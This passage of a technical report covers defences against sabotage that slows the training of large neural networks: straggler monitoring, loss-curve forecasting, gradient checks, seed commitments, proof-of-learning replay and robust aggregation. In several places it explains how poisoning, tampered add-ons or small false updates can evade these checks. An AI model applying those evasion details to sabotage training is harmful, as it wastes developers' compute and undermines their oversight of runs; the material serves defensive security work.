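Storing all this for every GPU would take far too much space. For each kernel, ARGUS sorts the recorded times into clusters and keeps only each cluster's run count, median and 99th percentile. This shrinks the data from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes per worker per step. Workers with the same role should run the same kernels in about the same time, so ARGUS rebuilds an approximate distribution of times for each worker and flags any worker whose distribution is unusually far from the rest.

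In tests on 8 and 32 GPUs, the monitor made training less than 2% slower. PyTorch's profiler made it 20% to 44% slower and eventually ran out of memory. Even a 2% slowdown would cost about $8.6 million on the 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs priced earlier at $432 million. A developer would easily recover that on a cluster like ByteDance's, where Lin and colleagues found that stragglers wasted a tenth of the GPU time, but perhaps not on one that already runs smoothly.

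Five cases from Tencent's cluster give an idea of what such a monitor finds.

| Job | Fault | What the automatic checks did |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 GPUs | Slow GPUs raised the step time from 4 seconds to over 200 | Found the slow workers |
| About 500 GPUs | Faulty links in two machines kept throughput steadily low | Step-time check missed it, kernel comparison found it |
| About 4,000 GPUs | One worker took 1.9 times as long as its peers over part of each step | Raised no alert |
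| About 4,000 GPUs | Software that compiled itself during training made one operation about 40 times as long | Noticed the spikes but not the cause |
| About 10,000 GPUs | Eight slow workers raised the step time from about 30 seconds to over 90 | Found the slow workers |

The steady fault in the 500-GPU job most resembles a careful attack, because the step time never changed. Engineers knew that throughput was lower than expected, but checks on step time and on the phases of a step found nothing wrong. They traced the fault to the two machines only by comparing individual kernels.

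In the third case, the job trained on images of many shapes, so one worker could naturally take two or three times as long as another, and a worker that was 1.9 times as slow fell within the normal range. Workers also wait for each other at the end of a step, which evened out their total times. An engineer found the slow worker by checking the charts by hand. In a job with this much natural variation, an attacker could slow one worker considerably without setting off an alarm.

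### Forecasting the loss curve

None of these monitors would detect an attack in which steps take the normal time but the model learns less from each one. To detect that, the developer needs a forecast of the loss curve, usually made by training smaller models by the same method. The smaller models' curves end at different losses, so the developer first has to put them on a common scale.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, normalise each curve as

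ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

where x is the completed share of the run, L(x) is the loss at that point, L(1) is the final loss and L₀ is the floor. Every normalised curve ends at 1. When they did this for models of about 10 million to 80 million weights, trained to predict image data or chess moves, the curves for different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. They call this scaling collapse.

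The normalised curves of different models match closely. With a constant learning rate, they differ about as much as repeated runs of one model do. When the learning rate falls towards zero, they differ less than repeated runs do, in some cases for the whole second half of the run. Qiu and colleagues explain that a lucky or unlucky run tends to stay that way until the end, so dividing a curve by its own final loss cancels much of the luck. The curves are also sensitive to mistakes. In one test, scaling the learning rate wrongly barely changed the final loss of the smaller models but visibly worsened the match.

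Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models with up to 3.9 billion weights, trained at the chip company Cerebras. The curves matched only if the models shared a learning rate schedule, the number of training tokens per weight, and a quantity they call the AdamW timescale:

τ = 1 / (ηλT)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step so that old updates fade. The timescale is roughly the share of the run during which an update still noticeably affects the weights.

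The final loss isn't known during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that makes the new curve fit the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of the way through. They then watch whether the two curves continue to match.

Comparing loss curves across model sizes exposed a real fault in a run with 1.8 billion weights and 424 billion tokens. The run's own loss curve showed a rise only after 90% of training, and only after smoothing. Comparison with the curve of a model with 500 million weights showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60%, some 127 billion tokens earlier, when the job restarted on a different set of processors. The cause was a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only with certain microbatch sizes. Bergsma and colleagues fixed it, went back to a point before the trouble and got a curve that followed the smaller model's closely.

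Forecasts are less accurate without a matching small run. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a general formula to models with 111 million weights and used it to predict the normalised curves of models with 610 million, with an average error of about 1%. By the scaling-law conversion used earlier, a 1% gap in the final loss of a large language model can correspond to a slow-down factor of about 1.5, so a victim relying on such a forecast could fail to notice that a third of the training budget had been wasted.

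### Measuring the gap sideways

When the loss curve runs above the forecast, the horizontal gap between the two curves is a better measure of wasted compute than the vertical gap (the difference in loss at the same step), which a developer will probably measure instead. To find the horizontal gap, the developer looks up how much compute the run was forecast to use to reach its current loss, then divides the compute spent so far by that amount. The result is the slow-down factor up to that point.

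The same gap between actual and forecast loss can mean very different amounts of waste. The table assumes that the actual loss is always 0.012 above the forecast. It uses the earlier example, with a floor of 1.69, a planned final loss of 2.00 and an exponent of 0.15.

| Share of run completed | Forecast loss | Vertical gap | Extra compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.309 | 0.5% | 14% |
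| 10% | 2.128 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 100% | 2.000 | 0.6% | 29% |

The loss curve flattens as training goes on, so it takes more and more compute to reduce the loss by the same amount. A developer who set an alarm at a fixed difference in loss would miss the most wasted compute at the end of the run.

Vertical gaps can also make researchers less concerned about waste when there is no attack. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, describes training a model on twice the ideal amount of data for its size as "nearly free", because the loss is less than 0.5% worse than that of an ideal model with the same compute. In the language-model example, closing a 0.5% gap at the end of training takes about 24% more compute. That figure doesn't apply directly to image generators, which have different scaling constants, but a small percentage difference in loss doesn't by itself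 show that little compute is wasted.

The horizontal gap between the forecast and actual loss curves understates the slow-down if it is measured mid-run while the learning rate is falling. A lower learning rate reduces the random jitter in the weights, which lowers the loss. The forecast puts the current loss at an earlier step, when the learning rate was higher. More of the slowed run's drop in loss therefore comes from the lower learning rate, and it has learned less than the forecast run would have by that earlier step. A comparison at the end of two full schedules avoids this.

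### A slow-down that the forecast absorbs

The method that exposed the fault at Cerebras works much less well if the interference starts with the first step. Qiu and colleagues explain scaling collapse with the formula

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the amount of training, p is the number of weights, and constant multipliers are left out. A slow-down factor of s turns t into t/s, which multiplies the middle term by s^μ at every point on the curve, including the last. Dividing by the final loss then cancels most of the change.

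In an example run, the loss floor is 1.69, the planned final loss is 2.00 with the reducible part split equally between the two terms, and the exponent μ is 0.35. Slowing this run by a factor of 1.3 raises the final loss to about 2.015. If the developer divides each curve by its own final loss, as Bergsma and colleagues do, the normalized loss at the halfway point rises only from 1.021 to 1.023. Aligning the slowed curve with the reference between 25% and 50% of the run hides the attack even better, because the slowed curve would end about 0.3% below the reference and the run would look slightly better than planned.

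The developer can avoid this by predicting the final loss from smaller runs instead of fitting it to the run in progress. In the example, the finished run's loss would then be 0.7% above the forecast. Bergsma and colleagues considered this method but used alignment in their experiments. Alignment is good for finding when a change happened during a run, but an independent forecast of the final loss protects better against an attack that was present from the start.

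### Noise in the loss

Individual batches differ so much that a raw loss curve can hide a large slow-down. In a model with 250 million weights, Chickering and colleagues found that over 10,000 steps, the noise from batch to batch was about 4 to 7 times as large as the improvement in the loss.

Suppose the noise figure is a standard deviation and the noise is independent from step to step. If a developer compared the average loss of the first 1,000 steps with that of the last 1,000, the uncertainty would still be 18% to 31% of the improvement. A slow-down factor of 1.3 reduces the improvement by roughly a quarter, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance over this period.

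Testing checkpoints on the same data every time removes most of the problem. Chickering and colleagues used 100,000 fixed samples and a running average of the model's weights, which gave much smoother curves. Bergsma and colleagues tested a checkpoint after every 5% of training on 493 million tokens of text held back from training. The held-back text also helped avoid false alarms. In the longest runs of their larger models, the training loss departed from the reference near the end because it improved unusually fast, but the loss on held-back text stayed in line with projections.

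### Gradient checks and comparison runs

A change in the gradients can reveal interference before the loss does. Many developers log the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared components, which measures the gradient's overall size. The noise that Rahaman and colleagues added late in training was 10 to 45 times the natural spread of the components, so it would have raised the norm by about the same factor. The developer would have to measure the norm after the malicious add-on had acted, because a reading taken just before would look normal.

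The gradient's norm doesn't measure its direction. In the orthogonal gradient attack of Bouaziz and colleagues, a gradient can have an ordinary size and still not improve the model. To check the direction, a developer can compute a second gradient on a small set of trusted data and take its dot product with the training gradient, as in the formula for that attack. If the product stays near zero while the model still has much to learn, something is wrong with the updates.

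Smaller runs might also supply a baseline for gradients. Qiu and colleagues found that gradient variance divided by the reducible loss followed nearly the same curve in models of different sizes. They used this to explain scaling collapse and didn't test whether it exposes tampering. Gradients can also become unstable without an attacker. The Solar Open team had an unstable gradient norm because they had put too many tokens in each batch.

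Once a developer suspects a problem, controlled comparison runs are the best way to find its source. The developer starts two copies from the same checkpoint and changes one thing between them, such as the machines, the software or the data. If the copy with freshly installed software learns faster, the old software is probably the cause. Bergsma and colleagues found their numerical error this way, by varying the batch size and checking which runs deviated from the reference curve. The comparison can't reveal a cause that both copies share, so two copies trained on the same poisoned dataset will be equally slow.

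### Clients that don't converge

In federated learning, the server can't inspect the clients' data or machines, but it can keep a history of what each one sends. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, built an early defence, attestedFL, on this idea. It calculates how far each client's model is from the shared one:

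Δⱼ(t) = ‖wⱼ(t+1) − w(t)‖

where wⱼ is the model that client j returns and w is the shared model it started from. An honest client's distance should shrink as training converges. The server measures how quickly it shrinks, gives recent rounds more weight, and excludes clients whose convergence speed is more than four standard deviations below the average. (The formula as printed accepts these clients and rejects the others, but the text describes the opposite.)

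In a test with phone location data, attackers sent false updates from a chosen point in training onwards, and the speed test raised accuracy by 41% on average compared with no defence. The data came from ten travellers, one per client. No member of a group smaller than 18 can be more than four standard deviations from the group's average, so Al Mallah and colleagues must have applied their threshold in some way other than comparing the ten clients with each other.

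Two further tests check whether a client's successive updates point in similar directions and whether its model gets worse on a small validation set. A client whose model fails to improve still passes the validation test, because the server's validation data may not suit every client. The defence also does not flag a client that always agrees with the shared model. Al Mallah and colleagues argue correctly that such a client can't stop the model from converging, but it can delay convergence. If two clients in ten return the model unchanged, the average update is a fifth smaller, and training may need about 1.25 times as many rounds.

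### When the baseline is wrong or missing

All these comparisons depend on a clean baseline. If a developer trains the small reference models with the same poisoned data or tampered library, the forecast may already include the slow-down. Scaling collapse may not expose this. Qiu and colleagues point out that a change which multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor at every model size does not change the normalised curves. They were discussing helpful changes, but the same reasoning applies to harmful ones. Reference runs are more useful if the developer trains at least some of them on different machines, with separately obtained software and data.

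A new training method has no baseline, and a run that departs from an old baseline may do so harmlessly. For example, the loss curves of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, don't coincide, because the models had different numbers of tokens per weight and different timescales. Making a new baseline takes fairly little compute if the small model keeps the same tokens per weight, since a model with a tenth of the weights then needs a tenth of the tokens and about a hundredth of the compute. The 500-million-weight reference model at Cerebras was closer in size to the model it was used to check, and training it took about a thirteenth of the compute. But small runs can't reveal problems that arise only at full scale, such as the storage bottleneck on Lablup's cluster.

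An attacker who tampers with the training software could also make it log false step times or losses. The developer could still time the run with an independent clock and measure the true loss by testing saved checkpoints on a separate machine.

### Slow is not the same as sabotaged

Even a precise measurement of a slow-down seldom shows who or what caused it. In the last of Tencent's cases, the 10,000-GPU job, another monitoring system had reported a network port failure on one of the slow machines, and operations staff had scheduled a network repair. ARGUS showed that the delay was in pure calculation, which doesn't use the network, so the repair would not have helped. Replacing the machines fixed the problem. An attacker could cause a similar distraction on purpose.

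The numerical error at Cerebras was an ordinary bug, but an investigator might have taken it for sabotage. It began when a job moved to new processors, appeared only under particular settings, and did its damage without stopping the run. A deliberate change to the same code could have produced the same curve, and an investigator could tell the two apart only from the history of the code and of who had access to it.

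Victims may not find the culprit quickly even when the symptoms are obvious. According to the former colleagues, the interference at ByteDance went on for months, although jobs kept stopping.

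## Can a slow-down be prevented, proved or undone?

Each defence against slow-downs works against only some attacks. A record of the data order doesn't help when the network is congested, and a filter for bad images won't detect a tampered library. The table pairs each attack with the defence that fits it best.

| Attack | Best-fitting defence | When the defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine data in a harmful order | A random order fixed in advance, and a log of what reached the model | The log lists only what the program requested |
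| Altered training images | Filtering, or leaving out a suspect source | The images look like ordinary hard examples |
| Rearranged starting weights | Recalculating them with clean software | The "clean" software has the same flaw |
| Tampered dropout or gradients | Re-running some steps with clean software | The attack lasts only a few steps |
| False updates from a few workers | Medians or trimmed means | The false values are close to honest ones |
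| Late workers or congested links | Timing the steps and keeping spare machines | Every machine is equally slow |

### Committing to a random order

A harmful order is hard to spot because all the data are genuine. Shumailov and colleagues therefore conclude that developers must be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

A developer can let others check the order of the training examples by committing to that order in advance. Before training, the developer chooses a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the seed changes but doesn't reveal the seed. After the run, the developer publishes the seed, and anyone can regenerate the order and compare it with the log. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the choice of examples depends only on a public seed and the step number, so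 an auditor can check one step without working through the earlier ones. The scheme also has a private mode, in which the seed stays secret.

The log is small. BioMatrix's epoch had about 36,400 steps with 1,024 sequences each, so a list of every sequence number would fill about 300 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) puts such a list and the training data into a hash tree, in which each hash is computed from the ones below it. The developer signs the top hash, and if an entry is changed later, the recomputed top hash no longer matches the signed one.

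A compromised disk could return different examples from the ones the program requested, and a log of the requests would not show the swap. The program should therefore hash each batch just before the model trains on it.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a way to use a model's saved checkpoints to confirm that it was trained on the listed data. Just after a language model trains on a text, its loss on that text is unusually low compared with its loss on unseen text, and the gap then gradually shrinks. An auditor can look for this dip in the checkpoints. The checks add as little as 1.3% to a run's compute, but they don't show the order of the examples between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues also accept that any check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples.

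Testing whether the numbers look random is a weaker safeguard. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), an attacker can flip selected bits in a random number generator, and NIST's standard tests, at their default settings, are very unlikely to detect it. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found machine learning software that sets its seed from a fixed string or the system time, which an attacker could guess. Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces unsafe random functions with safer ones. They report a moderate loss of speed if it finds those functions by analysing the code before the run, and a significant one if it tests the numbers during the run. RNGGuard wouldn't stop a component that rearranges the data after the generator has produced its numbers.

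A committed seed protects the starting weights too. Grosse and colleagues' attack rearranges the weights without changing their average or spread, and Choi and colleagues warn that statistical checks on starting weights are too loose to rely on. But a developer who regenerates the weights from the seed with separately installed software would see the rearrangement at once.

### Filtering out hard examples

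A filter can easily remove gibberish, duplicates and many wrong labels. The images that Chen and Li altered to slow training are harder to filter out, because they keep their correct labels and differ from clean images mainly in being ambiguous. Dropping every image that a trained model classifies with low confidence would remove most of them, but also many unaltered images that are naturally hard to classify.

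Suppose the attacker has altered 18% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a filter removes 90% of the altered images and 10% of the clean ones. That leaves 37,800 images, 900 of them altered. If altered images teach the model nothing, the extra training they cause falls from about 22% to about 2%. But the filter has also removed 4,100 clean images, probably the most difficult ones, which the model may need to learn the boundaries between classes. If nobody had attacked the dataset, the same filter would discard 5,000 clean images for no benefit.

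A developer can test whole data sources without judging each image. With ten suppliers, it could train ten small models, each without a different supplier's data, and see whether one learns much faster than the others. If each small run took a hundredth of the full run's compute, the test would add 10% to the compute needed. It would show which supplier's data slow learning, but not whether the supplier intended this.

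### What a signature proves

A reproducible build gives more assurance than a package signature, because independent people can compile the published source code and check that they get an identical file. Both help against someone who swaps a file on a download server, but neither shows what the software does to the gradients when it runs.

Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on AiSPY, their fake accelerator, and none flagged it. AiSPY opens no network connections, starts no other programs, and does the same kind of calculations as legitimate add-ons. Isolating add-ons from the gradients isn't an easy solution, because add-ons get much of their speed from working directly on the data in memory.

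A developer can test an add-on by calculating the gradient of one batch twice from the same checkpoint, once with the add-on and once without, and comparing the results. AiSPY only started adding noise more than halfway through training, so this test would have found nothing in the first hour.

### Re-running part of a run

The same kind of comparison works on longer stretches of training. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains on the logged data up to the next checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model, for example after it was stolen. It also suggested using the method to check outside workers in a distributed run, who might return incorrect updates by accident or on purpose.

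The two sets of weights rarely match exactly, even if nobody has interfered. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. Different types of GPU split up long sums differently, and the tiny discrepancies grow over many steps.

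Proof-of-learning therefore has to allow some error. Choi and colleagues measure it as

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

where W₀ is the first checkpoint, W is the next one and Ŵ is the auditor's version of W. The error is thus the gap between the two results as a share of the distance the weights moved.

An attack can slow training and stay within this tolerance. Suppose it shortens every update by 9% without changing its direction, and the weights move in a straight line. The error is 0.09/0.955, or 9.4%, so an auditor who allowed 10% would accept the segment. The run would need about 10% more steps.

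*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the tolerance as a basic weakness, because nobody has a precise model of how much hardware noise to expect. It also criticises a shortcut in the original scheme, in which the auditor saves time by re-running only the largest updates in each epoch. A forger who knows this rule can control which updates the auditor checks. The rule is even less suitable for finding slow-downs, because the auditor would skip the updates that an attack has shrunk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed attack-resistant proof-of-learning as a problem for future research.

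### Exact replay and its price

If honest replays always gave identical weights, the auditor wouldn't need a tolerance and could detect even a 1% change to the updates. Developers can already force repeatable results on a single type of GPU, though this slows training. Getting the same results across different types is harder.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes most of the discrepancies by doing each calculation with 64-bit numbers and rounding the result to 32 bits. Occasionally a result lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. In these cases the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50 and for a 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2.

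*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. The method is for a client who hires two companies to do the same training. If the results differ, the companies compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. The client then recalculates only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, each company repeats less than 6% of its training, but the client has already paid for the whole run twice.

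*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that avoids storing a full checkpoint for every step. It records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, then re-runs a random 1% of the updates. The system decides whether to check an update only after recording its result, so a cheating trainer can't run only the checked updates honestly.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a mathematical guarantee without revealing the data or the weights, but they are far too slow for a whole training run. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, even when only a small add-on to the model is trained. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps on one GPU would take two to four weeks.

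| Method | Test | Effect on training time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2 | 20% to 40% longer | The trainer must store the rounding log |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama model with 1 billion weights | 67% longer on an A100 GPU, 374% on an older T4 | One GPU and 32-bit numbers only |
| Liu and Sharma | Model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs | Up to 19% longer | It re-runs the trainer's own program |
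| Zero-knowledge proof | Fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights | Proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step | Cost |

These overheads also slow training. A 19% overhead on the $432 million run priced earlier would cost $82 million, almost as much as the 20% slow-down it might help to expose. A company that only wants to check its own run can skip most of these measures because it doesn't have to convince outsiders. If it already saves checkpoints, re-running 5% of the segments on the same type of GPU takes about 5% of the run's compute.

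Replay confirms that the trainer followed the program, but not that the program was good. If the training data contain Chen and Li's altered images, the auditor will train on the same images and get the same weights. Matching weights also don't reveal delays, because a step gives the same weights whether it finishes late or on time.

Most of these schemes assume that a client or a regulator distrusts the trainer, but the victim of a slow-down is the trainer, which may not be able to trust its own software. Liu and Sharma's system re-runs the compiled program that the trainer supplied. If a tampered library had already altered that program, the replay would repeat the tampering and detect nothing wrong. To expose a malicious add-on, the trainer has to replay the segment with software from a separate source.

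Training inside a protected area of the processor is much faster than producing a mathematical proof of the training, but the developer must trust the chip maker. An attacker can also still manipulate the timing, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues showed when they used the operating system's control over threads to damage a model.

### The chance of catching an attack

An auditor who replays a random share q of the segments will catch at least one of m altered segments with a probability of

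1 − (1 − q)^m

This assumes that replaying an altered segment always exposes it.

| Altered segments | 5% replayed | 1% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Long attacks are easy to catch. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model trained for 450,000 steps with a checkpoint about every 250 steps, which divides the run into about 1,800 segments. Noise like AiSPY's, which affected at least the last 13% of each run, would alter more than 230 of them. An auditor who replayed 5% of the segments with clean software would almost certainly find the attack.

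A brief attack with lasting effects is much harder to catch. If it falls within one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of finding it, even if the model takes a long time to recover. Shorter segments raise the auditor's chance without requiring more replaying. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, a 250-step attack would cover 25 segments and the chance would rise to 72%, but the developer would have to save 25 times as many checkpoints.

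Liu and Sharma can check single updates because they store fingerprints instead. Checking 1% of updates gives them about a 92% chance of catching a 250-step attack. Their formal guarantee has the same form as the calculation above, and the probability of missing k false updates is at most εᵏ. For tampering that changes the optimiser's saved state, such as the running averages in Adam, ε is 0.99. It can be much closer to 1 if an attacker changes only the weights, in ways that leave the fingerprint intact, although such changes noticeably harmed the model's ordinary output in their tests.

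A developer can choose some of the segments to replay instead of picking them all at random. The first segment is always worth replaying, and so are those around a loss spike, a restart or a change of machines. This rule would have picked out the right segment at Cerebras, where the numerical error began at a restart. Random checks are still necessary for an attack that begins in the middle of a run without any of these events.

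### Outvoting false updates

In a distributed run, the server can limit the harm from a few dishonest workers without re-running any computation. With ordinary averaging, any single worker can shift the result by any amount. Suppose eight honest workers send the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 for one component of the gradient, and two attackers each send −5. The honest average is 1.0, but the average of all ten is −0.2, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

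The median is the middle of the sorted values, here 0.95. A trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If the server drops two from each end, the result is 0.9. The server does this separately for every component.

Both methods prevent the reversal but still allow a slow-down. If the attackers send 0.6 instead of −5, their values resemble honest ones, and the trimmed mean is again 0.9. No pair of false values could push the mean lower in this example, but the weight moves 10% less than it should. Baruch and colleagues based their attack on small shifts like this.

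Robust aggregation can also slow training when nobody is attacking. If the workers' gradients are normally distributed, the median of many workers has about 57% more variance than the average, so the server would need about 57% more workers to get an equally precise update. Shallue and colleagues found that halving a small batch roughly doubles the number of steps, so using the median with small batches could require up to 57% more steps. With very large batches, the extra noise would matter little. A trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the values from each end has only about 6% more variance than the average.

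Rare information is more easily lost. If only two of ten workers have text in a certain language, the other eight may send zeros for the weights that handle it. The median is then zero, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. The model learns nothing about that language from the step, even if every worker is honest.

These methods assume that most workers are honest. If every machine has installed the same malicious add-on, all the gradients are wrong, so their median is wrong too.

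### Going back or carrying on

Once a developer finds an attack, the obvious remedy is to return to the last checkpoint from before it began. This discards all the training since then, so the later the developer finds the attack, the more training is lost. Going back isn't always the best choice, because a slowed model has still learned something.

Suppose an attack begins at step 200,000 of a 450,000-step run. The table shows how many steps' worth of training the developer loses if they go back to before the attack, and how many if they remove the cause and carry on.

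| Steps before discovery | Going back | Carrying on after a slow-down factor of 1.3 | Carrying on after a full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 58 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,308 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 23,077 | 200,000 |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 57,692 | 200,000 |

If the whole run costs $432 million, every 10,000 steps cost $9.6 million. After a steady slow-down, carrying on is always cheaper than going back. If the attack erased the model's progress, going back is cheaper unless the developer takes more than 200,000 steps to notice, because by then the model has relearned more than it lost. A developer who suspects that the attacker also planted a backdoor may prefer to go back regardless of the cost.

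A training run can be rolled back only if a clean checkpoint still exists. For a model with 10 billion weights, each checkpoint takes about 120 gigabytes if the weights and Adam's running averages are all stored as 32-bit numbers, so keeping all 1,800 would take 216 terabytes. Keeping one every 10,000 steps would take 5.4 terabytes, but a rollback could then require repeating up to 10,000 extra steps.

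A rollback fails if the cause is still there. Training will use the same poisoned images again, and the same add-on will disturb the gradients again. New machines don't help if they install the same infected package. The rollback at Cerebras worked because Bergsma and colleagues had corrected the loss code first.

An attacker could even use rollbacks to delay training. If someone could cause a loss spike every 1,000 steps, and the developer went back 100 steps each time, as PaLM's developer did, the rollbacks alone would make a run about 11% longer.

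Training for longer is the simplest remedy when the interference has stopped and the weights are sound. The extra training may take far longer than the attack did, as Shumailov and colleagues' one-epoch attack suggests. A run near the end of its learning rate schedule will also need a new schedule.
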